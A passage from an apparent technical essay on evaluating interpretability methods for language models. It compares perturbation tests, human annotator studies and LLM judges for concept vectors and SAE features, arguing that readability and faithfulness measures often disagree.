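Projecting out the concept vector flips the prediction, so the perturbation test gives a positive result. The human study does too, because annotators who see "fake", "parody" and "ripped" guess "negative". But copying had no influence on the prediction. Both results come from the sentiment that the cluster picked up from its reviews, so the human study does not independently confirm the perturbation test.

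This mechanism explains only part of the damage a removal does. If purity alone decided the damage, the models with the purest vectors should show the largest drops. Garg and colleagues report both quantities for CLVQ-VAE. In each cell of the table, the first number is the average purity (the share of a vector's tokens that come from its more common class), and the second is the relative drop in the probe's accuracy.

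| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69%; 93.2% | 67%; 35.6% | 76%; 13.3% | 69%; 30.0% |
| Toxic comments | 65%; 32.8% | 60%; 18.0% | 66%; 5.9% | 62%; 30.1% |
| AG News | 35%; 86.4% | 36%; 13.0% | 47%; 1.6% | 39%; 15.1% |

Llama had the purest vectors and the smallest drop on all three datasets. So removing a vector isn't necessarily damaging just because the vector leans towards a class. But the models differ in many other ways, including how the test builds their sentence representations, so we can't tell from the table how much leakage contributes to the drop within one model. Comparing the drops from removing pure and mixed vectors in the same model would be more informative.

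### Top examples that look alike

People can also agree on a pattern because of how researchers chose the examples. Researchers often interpret a neuron or an SAE feature by looking at the few inputs that activate it most. These inputs can have something obvious in common even if the other inputs that activate it do not.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, 2021) came across this problem while trying to interpret single neurons in BERT's last layer. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels included some in which characters took a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of something. Each set suggested a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

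The researchers then ran a blind test in which two annotators decided whether each set of ten sentences contained a pattern. Some sets were the top examples for a neuron, others were the top examples for a random direction in the activations, and the rest were sentences drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
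| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful to annotators as neurons did, and their patterns were about equally strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. Training had not singled out the random directions, so the patterns annotators found in them are weak evidence that BERT treats any of them as a unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

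Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the collection. Some directions did have a steadier meaning. Particular words became more or less common all the way along them, though often in only one collection. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

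The study is small and used a BERT model without fine-tuning. Its warning applies most directly to SAE features shown through their strongest examples. LACOAT avoids this kind of selection by randomly sampling its five last-layer sentences from the cluster. Word clouds fall between the two because they show only the most frequent tokens.

### Words people would have chosen

When researchers score an explanation by how well it matches people's choices, the score depends partly on how closely the model's reasoning resembles human reasoning. A method that always highlighted the words people expect would score well even if the classifier relied on something else.

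In their 2023 study, Zhao and colleagues treated the words that annotators considered causal as the correct answer. The annotators' kappa was only 0.41, so they often disagreed about which words those were. Higher agreement would have made the labels more consistent, but they would still reflect what people find reasonable, which may not be what the model uses.

In one of the paper's examples, BERT misclassified a report about the US basketball team's game against Spain as "Sports", although the dataset files it under "World". HI-Concept highlighted words including "dream team" and "game". ConceptSHAP highlighted "leads", "as expected" and "on thursday", which Zhao and colleagues dismiss as uninformative. They may well be right about BERT. But a classifier could learn to associate "on thursday" with sport if the phrase was more common in the sports articles it was trained on, and the highlighted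 text alone can't show whether BERT did.

The researchers also note that concepts with high impact scores contain words that people see as important, and they take this as a sign that the impact score is valid. That inference works only if BERT relies on the words people expect. If BERT relied on something people don't expect, a valid impact score would not match people's judgments.

### Readable features in an untrained network

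A direct way to test whether readable concepts reflect learned reasoning is to look for them in an untrained network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters.

They trained SAEs on the activations of five versions of each model. The first was the ordinary trained model, and the second was the model before training. In the third and fourth, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. The third also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, while the fourth kept the trained embeddings. The fifth was a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector every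 time it appeared.

The researchers picked 100 features at random from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 50% is chance.

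For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in small models. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores separated trained networks from random ones, so the overlap does not occur in all models.

Text itself may supply much of the structure. Suppose an input vector combines a few active items from a long list *z*, plus some noise:

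*x* = *Dz* + noise

Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z* + *W* × noise

The same few items in *z* are active, but their directions have changed. Researchers can use an SAE to look for those items whether or not *W* contains anything learned. Heap and colleagues found some evidence in toy experiments that random networks preserve this kind of structure and may make it more pronounced, but they do not establish which effect explains their main result.

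The trained and randomised networks did differ on another measure, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Features in the randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as it would if the features were becoming more abstract. A label such as "the word 'dull'" can therefore accurately describe when a feature is active, and score well, in a network that has learned nothing about language.

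This result is the strongest experimental evidence that a feature can be readable without reflecting learned computation, but the raters were language models. People see patterns along random directions in BERT, which makes it more likely that they would also accept features from a random network, though nobody tested this in either study. A random network still computes something, and removing a feature might change its output, but there is no learned step for the feature's label to describe. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind can't show that SAEs trained on real models find anything of value, not that these SAEs find nothing.

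### Does a label predict the effect of an edit?

A label that correctly describes what part of a network does should predict what happens when researchers change that part. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and applied it to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL.

They first checked whether the descriptions predicted when neurons were active. They sampled 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original project. For each one, they collected sentences containing words that fitted the description and sentences containing words that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the words that activated the neurons. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was inactive on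 a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia.

The original scores hardly helped to identify the better descriptions. Their correlation with this stricter measure was −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten examples, five with the strongest activity and five chosen at random. The strongest examples all contain "2000", so the label looks perfect. Only a random example containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If a share *n* of the text contains "2001", the chance of drawing at least one such example is

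1 − (1 − *n*)⁵

For *n* = 0.1%, the label would pass about 99.5% of the time, even though half of it is false.

The second check used activation patching. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron *a* really carries the year, giving it the value *z* that it has on a source prompt *s* about another year should change the answer to the base prompt *b*. The label passes if

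output(*b*, with *a* = *z*) = output(*s*)

If the source year is 2000, the answer to the 2023 prompt should change to "2001". Huang and colleagues found little or no causal effect of this kind, even for neurons with the most confident descriptions.

Other neurons may carry the same information, however. The researchers trained linear probes to detect a description's subject from one or more neurons, and scored them with F1, which combines precision and coverage and has a maximum of 1. With one neuron, the score was 0.60 for neurons that matched the description and 0.29 for randomly chosen ones. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Because random neurons together carry so much of the information, replacing the value of one matching neuron might well change nothing. The null result is therefore evidence against the claim that these individual neurons control the answer, but it doesn't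 show that GPT-2 XL has no representation of years. Huang and colleagues themselves question whether neurons are the right unit to explain.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, describe an activation directly in English. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns the activation *h* into a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. Training reduces the distance between *h* and *ĥ*, and researchers report the share of variation that survives the round trip:

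1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

*h̄* is the average activation, and E means the average over many examples. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always giving the average activation. The score was about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score measures only whether a text picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that first lists the apologetic words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then adds a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, deleting the second part would not change the score, and replacing it with a false account of the state's purpose would affect the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

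The words "lifted", "fake", "parody" and "ripped" in a word cloud likewise identify a group of activations without showing what the group does in the classifier. Annotators who agree that the words concern copying have checked the description of the group, but not whether the model treats imitation as a fault.

The Anthropic researchers had already tested some of the claims in their descriptions by deleting them one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most, deleting false claims on a related subject hurt it less, and deleting unrelated false claims hurt it least. Šekrst and Geld interpret this as evidence that the score rewards closeness to the right subject, because if it measured truth, deleting either kind of false claim would have the same effect. True claims still tend to help, so the score is at least somewhat sensitive to accuracy. But the deleted claims were all about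 the input text rather than what the activation does, and the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

The method also makes intervention tests easier. In one case, the description of an activation at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The Anthropic researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time, which is evidence that the activation affects the choice of rhyme.

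Šekrst and Geld accept such evidence but warn against reading too much into it. In another case, changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description altered the model's choices. That shows a causal connection, but the activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and all three could respond to the edit in the same way. They recommend reporting what identifies a state separately from claims about its purpose, and marking each claim about purpose as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often false claims about purpose get through. It is most persuasive for claims that were never tested on whether they predict the model's behaviour.

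### What the guessing test has in its favour

The word-cloud study by Garg and colleagues tested more than agreement, because annotators had to name the model's prediction, and about half of the predictions were wrong. Shared language alone would lead people to the true sentiment of a review, which differs from the prediction when the model is wrong. For annotators to match these errors, a cloud must contain something specific to the model or to how the researchers chose the cloud. The overall score guarantees only that annotators matched at least 54% to 59% of the wrong predictions, but a much higher actual rate would be difficult to explain by agreement about ordinary meanings.

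Label leakage could still explain the result. If the model wrongly treats a review as positive, the review's activations may fall among those of positive reviews, and the cloud will look positive. The attribution method's choice of token could have the same effect. In the review that says a film "isn't so bad" but could have been better, a method that explains a "positive" prediction will favour words that push the score up. If it picks "bad" because the model has understood the phrase as mild praise, a cloud containing "fine" and "decent" shows annotators how the model interpreted the word in context, which a thesaurus could not do. If it picks a word such as "good", a list of synonyms would reveal the error just as well, because the useful information comes from the attribution method's choice of word.

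Another defense of leaky concepts is that the classifier may use the information that leaks. LACOAT's last-layer clusters separate positive from negative reviews, and the classification head has to do the same, so it would be true to say that the model used a "negative review" concept. But that would explain almost nothing to a reader who wanted to know what made the review look negative. The objection therefore applies to the more specific label, such as "imitation", which needs separate evidence.

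People also have to understand an explanation before they can use it. A list of 768 numbers may describe a concept vector perfectly and still be useless to someone deciding whether to trust a classifier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal) as separate qualities that a good explanation should combine. On this view, human studies measure something a good explanation needs.

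### Controls for human studies

The simplest control needs no new annotators. Researchers could take the existing guesses and compare each one with the model's prediction for a different sentence, chosen at random. Since annotators never saw the sentences, this is equivalent to showing them the wrong clouds. Kappa would remain exactly 0.864. If annotators guess "negative" a share *g* of the time and the model predicts it a share *p* of the time, the expected alignment rate is

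*gp* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*)

This equals 50% whenever *p* is one half. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how far above chance the real 78% is.

Shuffling the words between clouds tests coherence. If annotators still agreed on the randomly mixed clouds, a few strongly positive or negative words would be enough to produce agreement, and the grouping would matter little.

Researchers can use class-matched clouds to test for label leakage. For the Bridges review, they could replace the copying words with the cloud of another concept that comes from negative reviews to the same extent, perhaps one about slow pacing. If annotators guessed the prediction equally well from both clouds, their success would depend on the concept's class and not its meaning. In the perturbation test, researchers could separately remove the part of a concept vector that separates the classes and the part that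 remains, as in the example with copying and sentiment.

A randomised model would show how much agreement comes from ordinary language. Researchers would replace RoBERTa's weights with random ones of the same average and spread, repeat the procedure and show people the resulting clouds. These clouds might consist largely of single words or small groups of words. Annotators could easily agree about them, but should be unable to tell what the network predicted. Any agreement about these clouds can't come from what the model learned. A second version that kept the trained embeddings would separate the contribution of the word vectors from that of the later layers.

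None of these controls tests whether people can tell which concept the model uses. To test that, researchers could show annotators the Bridges review, the "negative" prediction and two clouds, and ask which concept's removal would change the prediction. Both concepts would come from salient words in the same review and lean equally towards "negative", so knowing the label would not help. The researchers would include only pairs in which removing one concept flips the full model's prediction and removing the other does not. Annotators who guessed would be right about 50% of the time. The less obvious cloud should be the right answer in some pairs, because otherwise annotators could succeed by choosing the reason they would give for calling the review negative.

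## Do perturbation scores, human ratings and LLM judges favour the same concepts?

If the concepts people find readable were also the ones a model relies on, researchers could replace perturbation tests with cheap ratings. Testing this requires scoring the same concepts in several ways and comparing the results. Researchers also have to check that each measure is consistent, because inconsistent scores can't agree reliably with another measure's.

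### Testing the measures

Psychologists have a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. A questionnaire is reliable if it gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of anxiety, and divergent validity if they don't correlate with measures of something else. If anxiety scores rose and fell with reading speed, the questionnaire would probably be testing reading.

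Li and colleagues applied these ideas to the neurons and SAE features from Pythia-70M on which they had compared perturbation measures. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of concepts and checks whether two measures put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ)/2.

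Readability was scored separately for each concept's input and output. Input readability concerns the tokens that activate the concept and the context words that matter most to that activation. Output readability concerns the tokens that become most likely when the concept is strongly active. One SAE feature did well on both, responding to words such as "north" and "eastern" and promoting "western", "bound" and "coast". The automatic score is the average similarity among the words, measured with a separate text-embedding model. Three people also rated both input and output from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a concept was a neuron or an SAE feature.

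| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Two human raters | About 0.75 | 88% |
| Automatic and human input readability | 0.56 | 78% |
| Two faithfulness measures | About 0.5 | 75% |
| Automatic input and output readability | Below 0.15 | Below 58% |
| Faithfulness and automatic readability | 0.0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |

The last row is what we would expect if faithfulness and readability are different properties. Knowing that one concept is more readable than another says little about which one affects the output more. Random error can't explain the low values, because Li and colleagues kept only measures with a reliability of at least 0.9. For ordinary correlations, the effect of error is

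observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

With both reliabilities at 0.9, measurement error would reduce a true correlation of 0.33 to 0.30. Kendall's τ doesn't follow the attenuation formula used here exactly, but error of that size would not make a strong relation look weak.

The small positive correlations may even overstate how closely readability and faithfulness are related. SAE features scored higher than neurons on every measure in the paper's comparison of methods, so pooling the two would produce some correlation even if readability and faithfulness were unrelated within each group.

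### Why 0.5 is a warning

To show that a score measures faithfulness, we need evidence that it agrees with other measures of faithfulness. A low correlation with readability is not enough, since random numbers would have one too. A τ of 0.5 between perturbation measures is modest if they are supposed to capture the same property. At that level, two researchers who chose different measures would disagree a quarter of the time about which of two concepts was more faithful.

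Even the average agreement of 0.5 partly reflects shared methods. Li and colleagues found that measures agreed more when they used the same perturbation or scored the output in the same way, so measures that share neither must agree less than average. A researcher who reports that readable concepts are "not the faithful ones" may therefore get a different answer by switching from ablation to small additions.

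Readability also covers more than one property, since the input and output scores were about as unrelated to each other as either was to faithfulness. A word cloud shows only the input side, so annotators who find it coherent have learned little about what the concept makes the model more likely to produce.

The results come from next-word prediction, mostly in the third layer of a very small model, but Li and colleagues found similar patterns in other layers and in GPT-2. The readability scores in the last row are also automatic and only partly match human judgements.

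### Readable features and steering in larger models

Later studies of larger models mostly test concepts by steering. Researchers add a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, then check whether the concept appears in the text. Steering and removal are both causal tests, but steering measures the effect of strengthening a concept instead of removing it, so a feature could pass one test and fail the other.

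Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored interpretability much as Heap and colleagues did, by how well a language model's description of a feature predicted which new passages would activate it. To score steering, they had an LLM judge rate the steered text on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a feature that produces the concept in broken sentences scores low.

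Across the 90 SAEs, the rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, in the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. It was −0.22 in the SAEs with about 520 active features per token, but each group had 15 SAEs, so a value like −0.22 could easily arise by chance.

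Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering and interpretability fell to about zero. The selection could have lowered the correlation by making the SAEs more alike in how well they steer. Wang and colleagues also compared whole SAEs, so their results don't show whether the more readable features within one SAE steer better.

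In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) tested individual features. They gave AI agents a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had them search 131,072 SAE features of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the best match. Selectivity measures how well a feature separates texts with the concept from other texts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The steering score, also out of 100, measures how much more the concept appears in the output when the model is steered with the feature than when it is not steered or is steered in a random direction.

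| Features chosen by | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Best agent on each measure | 92.91 | 31.47 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity but scored only about half as high on steering. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without being a good way to produce it. In a task about property listings, a feature that also responded to some unrelated advertisements steered more strongly than a more selective one, though it made more of the output degenerate.

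Some of the gap may arise because Tan and colleagues took some of the expert features from public collections of features known to steer. The two measures agreed on the Portuguese task. Three agents chose features with selectivity between 92 and 100, and all three features steered well, scoring 84 to 89. A fourth agent chose a feature with a selectivity of 42 and a steering score of zero. Low selectivity was a useful warning of poor steering on this task, although highly selective features did not always steer well across the 20 tasks.

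### What LLM judges rate

Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers increasingly ask language models to rate concepts instead. Garg and colleagues used four LLM judges to compare CLVQ-VAE with three other methods. Each judge saw the input text, the model's prediction, and each method's concept as a list of ten words or up to five sentences. The judges mainly rated how well each concept would "support making a prediction" of the given label if a model focused only on that concept, using a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good).

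This measures plausibility by design. The judges saw neither the activations nor any removal results, so they could judge only whether the words suited the label. The instructions also leniently allowed the top rating for a recognisable general connection.

| Method | Mean rating (1 to 3) | Win rate | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLVQ-VAE | 1.89 | 66.7% | 0.611 |
| Single-layer codebook | 1.82 | 44.4% | 0.458 |
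| Cross-layer SAE | 1.80 | 44.4% | 0.542 |
| Clustering | 1.68 | 44.4% | 0.472 |

All four methods had average ratings below "fair". CLVQ-VAE scored about 0.2 points higher than clustering, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings, and its lead over the single-layer codebook was much smaller.

Garg and colleagues state in their abstract that the judges ranked CLVQ-VAE's concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons. This figure is easy to misread because it is a pairwise win rate. They averaged each method's ratings within each setting (one model and one dataset), then compared the methods two at a time. A method that comes second of four wins two of its three comparisons, so it can have a win rate of 66.7% without ever coming first.

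The mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by a method's rank in each setting, helps to recover the placings. CLVQ-VAE's two scores fit only one pattern if the study covered at most the paper's twelve settings. It came first in a third of them, second in a third and third in a third:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.611

By the same calculation, the cross-layer SAE also came first in a third of the settings, but came last in half. CLVQ-VAE was the most consistent method, but a small difference in average rating could have decided any of these placings.

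Garg and colleagues present the LLM study as a way to make up for the small size of their human study. The LLM study covers more models and datasets, but the human annotators had to guess a hidden prediction, while the LLM judges were given the prediction and rated plausibility. Adding these ratings therefore can't make the estimate of how well people guess more precise.

### When do the judges agree?

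Garg and colleagues measured agreement among the judges with Kendall's W, which applies to rankings from more than two judges. If *n* judges rank *m* methods and *R*ᵢ is the sum of the ranks that method *i* receives, then

W = 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)), where *S* = Σᵢ (*R*ᵢ − *n*(*m* + 1)/2)²

If four judges rank four methods identically, the rank sums are 4, 8, 12 and 16. Their average is 10, so *S* is 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80 and W is 1. If the rank sums are all equal, W is 0.

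W is misleading near the bottom of its range because even random rankings produce some agreement. Their expected W is 1/*n*, or 0.25 for four judges. Converting W to the average rank correlation between two judges removes this effect:

average correlation = (*n*W − 1) / (*n* − 1)

| Dataset | Kendall's W | Average correlation between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.900 | 0.87 |
| Film reviews | 0.475 | 0.30 |
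| AG News | 0.225 | −0.03 |

The judges largely agreed on how to rank the methods for toxic comments, but on AG News their rankings agreed no better than random ones would, so the order of the methods there depends on which judges the researchers chose. Garg and colleagues call the AG News agreement weak but add that the overall ranking stays consistent across judges, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Two of the four judges were versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so even strong agreement would not give four independent judgements.

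### One method, two winners

Garg and colleagues found that removal and plausibility results disagreed within CLVQ-VAE. Its codebook vectors can be initialised in three ways before training. K-means initialisation uses the averages of clusters formed by distance. Spherical initialisation groups token representations by direction, then restores their typical length. The third method starts from randomly chosen token representations.

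| Initialisation | Settings with the lowest perturbed accuracy | Judges' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 7 of 12 | 58.3% |
| Spherical | 3 of 12 | 62.5% |
| Random | 2 of 12 | 25.0% |

The researchers suggest that k-means finds the features that matter to the model, while spherical initialisation gives concepts that fit human interpretation better. The evidence for this trade-off is thin. The judges favoured spherical initialisation in 15 of its 24 comparisons and k-means in 14 of its 24, and the reciprocal ranks imply that each came first in five settings.

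In the removal test, k-means beat spherical initialisation in eight of twelve settings, but twelve fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. Some of the wins were tiny, such as 5.94% against 5.98% accuracy for RoBERTa on film reviews. The result is clearer for random initialisation, which the judges rated much lower than the other two even though it had the largest effect on accuracy for Qwen on AG News and for BERT on toxic comments.

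Garg and colleagues used k-means initialisation when comparing their method with others in the removal test, but spherical initialisation in the LLM comparison. The largest drops in accuracy and the best ratings therefore come from different codebooks, so the paper's two headline results don't show that any one set of concepts did well on both.

### VQLC's judges and its removal test

The VQLC paper allows a more direct comparison because Yu and colleagues used both removal and LLM judges to compare the same three methods in the same twelve settings. Three LLM judges ranked the explanations for 50 inputs per setting. The researchers shuffled the order of the explanations, took the majority rank, and left out cases where no two judges agreed.

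These judges also knew the prediction. Yu and colleagues told them that the best explanation identifies "the most important semantic reason for why the model made its prediction". The judges saw only text, so they could not assess faithfulness and had to choose the reason that seemed most convincing. They also had instructions to prefer concepts that matched the specific topic of the input, which favours concepts similar to the text whether or not the model used them.

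VQLC had the largest change in confidence in seven settings and was the judges' favourite in eight, but the two sets of settings don't match, so the similar totals don't show that the two measures agree. Each cell below gives the method with the largest change in confidence, followed by the judges' favourite.

| Dataset | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | K-means; VQLC | K-means; VQLC | VQLC; LACOAT | VQLC; VQLC |
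| Toxic comments | K-means; VQLC | K-means; VQLC | VQLC; LACOAT | VQLC; VQLC |
| AG News | VQLC; LACOAT | VQLC; VQLC | VQLC; k-means | K-means; VQLC |

The two measures chose the same method in only three of the twelve settings. Randomly shuffling each measure's choices across the settings would give about five matches on average. Among all pairs of methods compared on RoBERTa, Llama and Qwen, 26 had different removal scores. Removal and the judges agreed on the better method in 12 of these, about what we would expect by chance.

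Many of the differences in confidence are very small, so some of the mismatches are probably noise. The mismatch is more striking for Llama on AG News, where the judges strongly preferred k-means (average rank 1.19, against 2.08 for VQLC) even though removing the k-means concepts changed the model's confidence the least.

The judges agreed reasonably well in eleven settings, where W was between 0.62 and 0.80. For Llama on AG News, W was 0.30, below the 0.33 that three judges would average by ranking at random. But the judges were allowed to give tied ranks and seem to have done so often in that setting, which can lower W even when their rankings don't contradict each other.

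### Can a language model stand in for a human rater?

An LLM judge may be useful for predicting how people would rate a concept. Li and colleagues tested this with LLM-Score, which rates a concept by how well a language model's description of it predicts its activity. LLM-Score correlated with human ratings of input readability (τ = 0.54), but barely with human ratings of output readability (τ = 0.09).

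The difference makes sense, because the language model is given only the text that activates the concept. A high LLM-Score is almost no guide to whether people would understand the tokens that the concept promotes. Even on the input side, the automatic similarity score did about as well, with a τ of 0.56, and cost far less than LLM-Score, which cost roughly $1 per concept. LLM-Score also varied too much between repeated runs to meet the paper's standard of reliability. Heap and colleagues found that scores of this kind can also be high for features of a randomised network.

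Researchers also have to decide which human response an LLM judge should imitate, because how people feel about an explanation can differ from how much it helps them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, asked participants to guess a classifier's output for beer reviews and rate their confidence. With explanations from COCKATIEL, one of the methods in LACOAT's human study, participants' accuracy rose from 81% to 97%, but their average confidence fell from 4.52 to 4.13. A judge that predicted confidence perfectly would have rated these explanations as harmful.

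The same paper also uses language models during training. One model describes a concept, another marks the words in new texts that fit the description, and the classifier learns to make its concepts match those marks. Sun and colleagues build the classifier to choose a label using only the strengths of its concepts, so the concepts have a role in the prediction by design. But once a judge's markings are part of the training goal, a good rating from a similar judge is no longer independent evidence that people will understand the concepts, which is why the researchers needed their separate human tests.

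### Making the judge predict

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task with right and wrong answers, predicting the outputs of the classifier under study. The language model first receives a description of the classifier's task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each class. It may then receive example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with the concepts behind each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts, which come without explanations.

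The language model sees no explanations at the end, so it has to learn something from the earlier ones that it can apply to other texts. This prevents the most direct form of label leakage. The score is the share of the model's predictions that match the classifier's, whether or not the classifier is right.

Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the experiment, far more than would be practical with people, using GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes activations by adding concepts together and never subtracting them, ranked first. Counting ties as half, NMF did better than giving no explanation in about 65% of comparisons, and SAEs did better in 57%. Principal component analysis did slightly worse than no explanation, at 47%. Two Gemini models gave similar rankings.

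The explanations made no clear difference when GPT-4o-mini could see the real class names, and it seems to have solved the task on its own and ignored the concepts. When the researchers replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. A judge that can already do the task can therefore make a helpful explanation look useless, or appear to have learned from an explanation it didn't use.

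Poché and colleagues also compared ConSim's rankings with four measures of faithfulness and found rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.46. These measures assess how well the concepts preserve the original activations and outputs, so the correlations are weak evidence about whether ConSim's rankings would match those from a removal test. ConSim also tended to rank methods higher when they had fewer active concepts, with a correlation of −0.62 between its rankings and the share of concepts active. Poché and colleagues conclude that ConSim measures some mixture of faithfulness and simplicity.

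ConSim improves on asking a judge whether an explanation sounds right, because the classifier's actual outputs determine the score. It still can't distinguish what causes those outputs from something that reliably appears alongside the cause, such as the word "dull" in reviews that a classifier judges only by their "2/10" score. It's also uncertain whether people would learn from the same explanations, since Poché and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with human participants.
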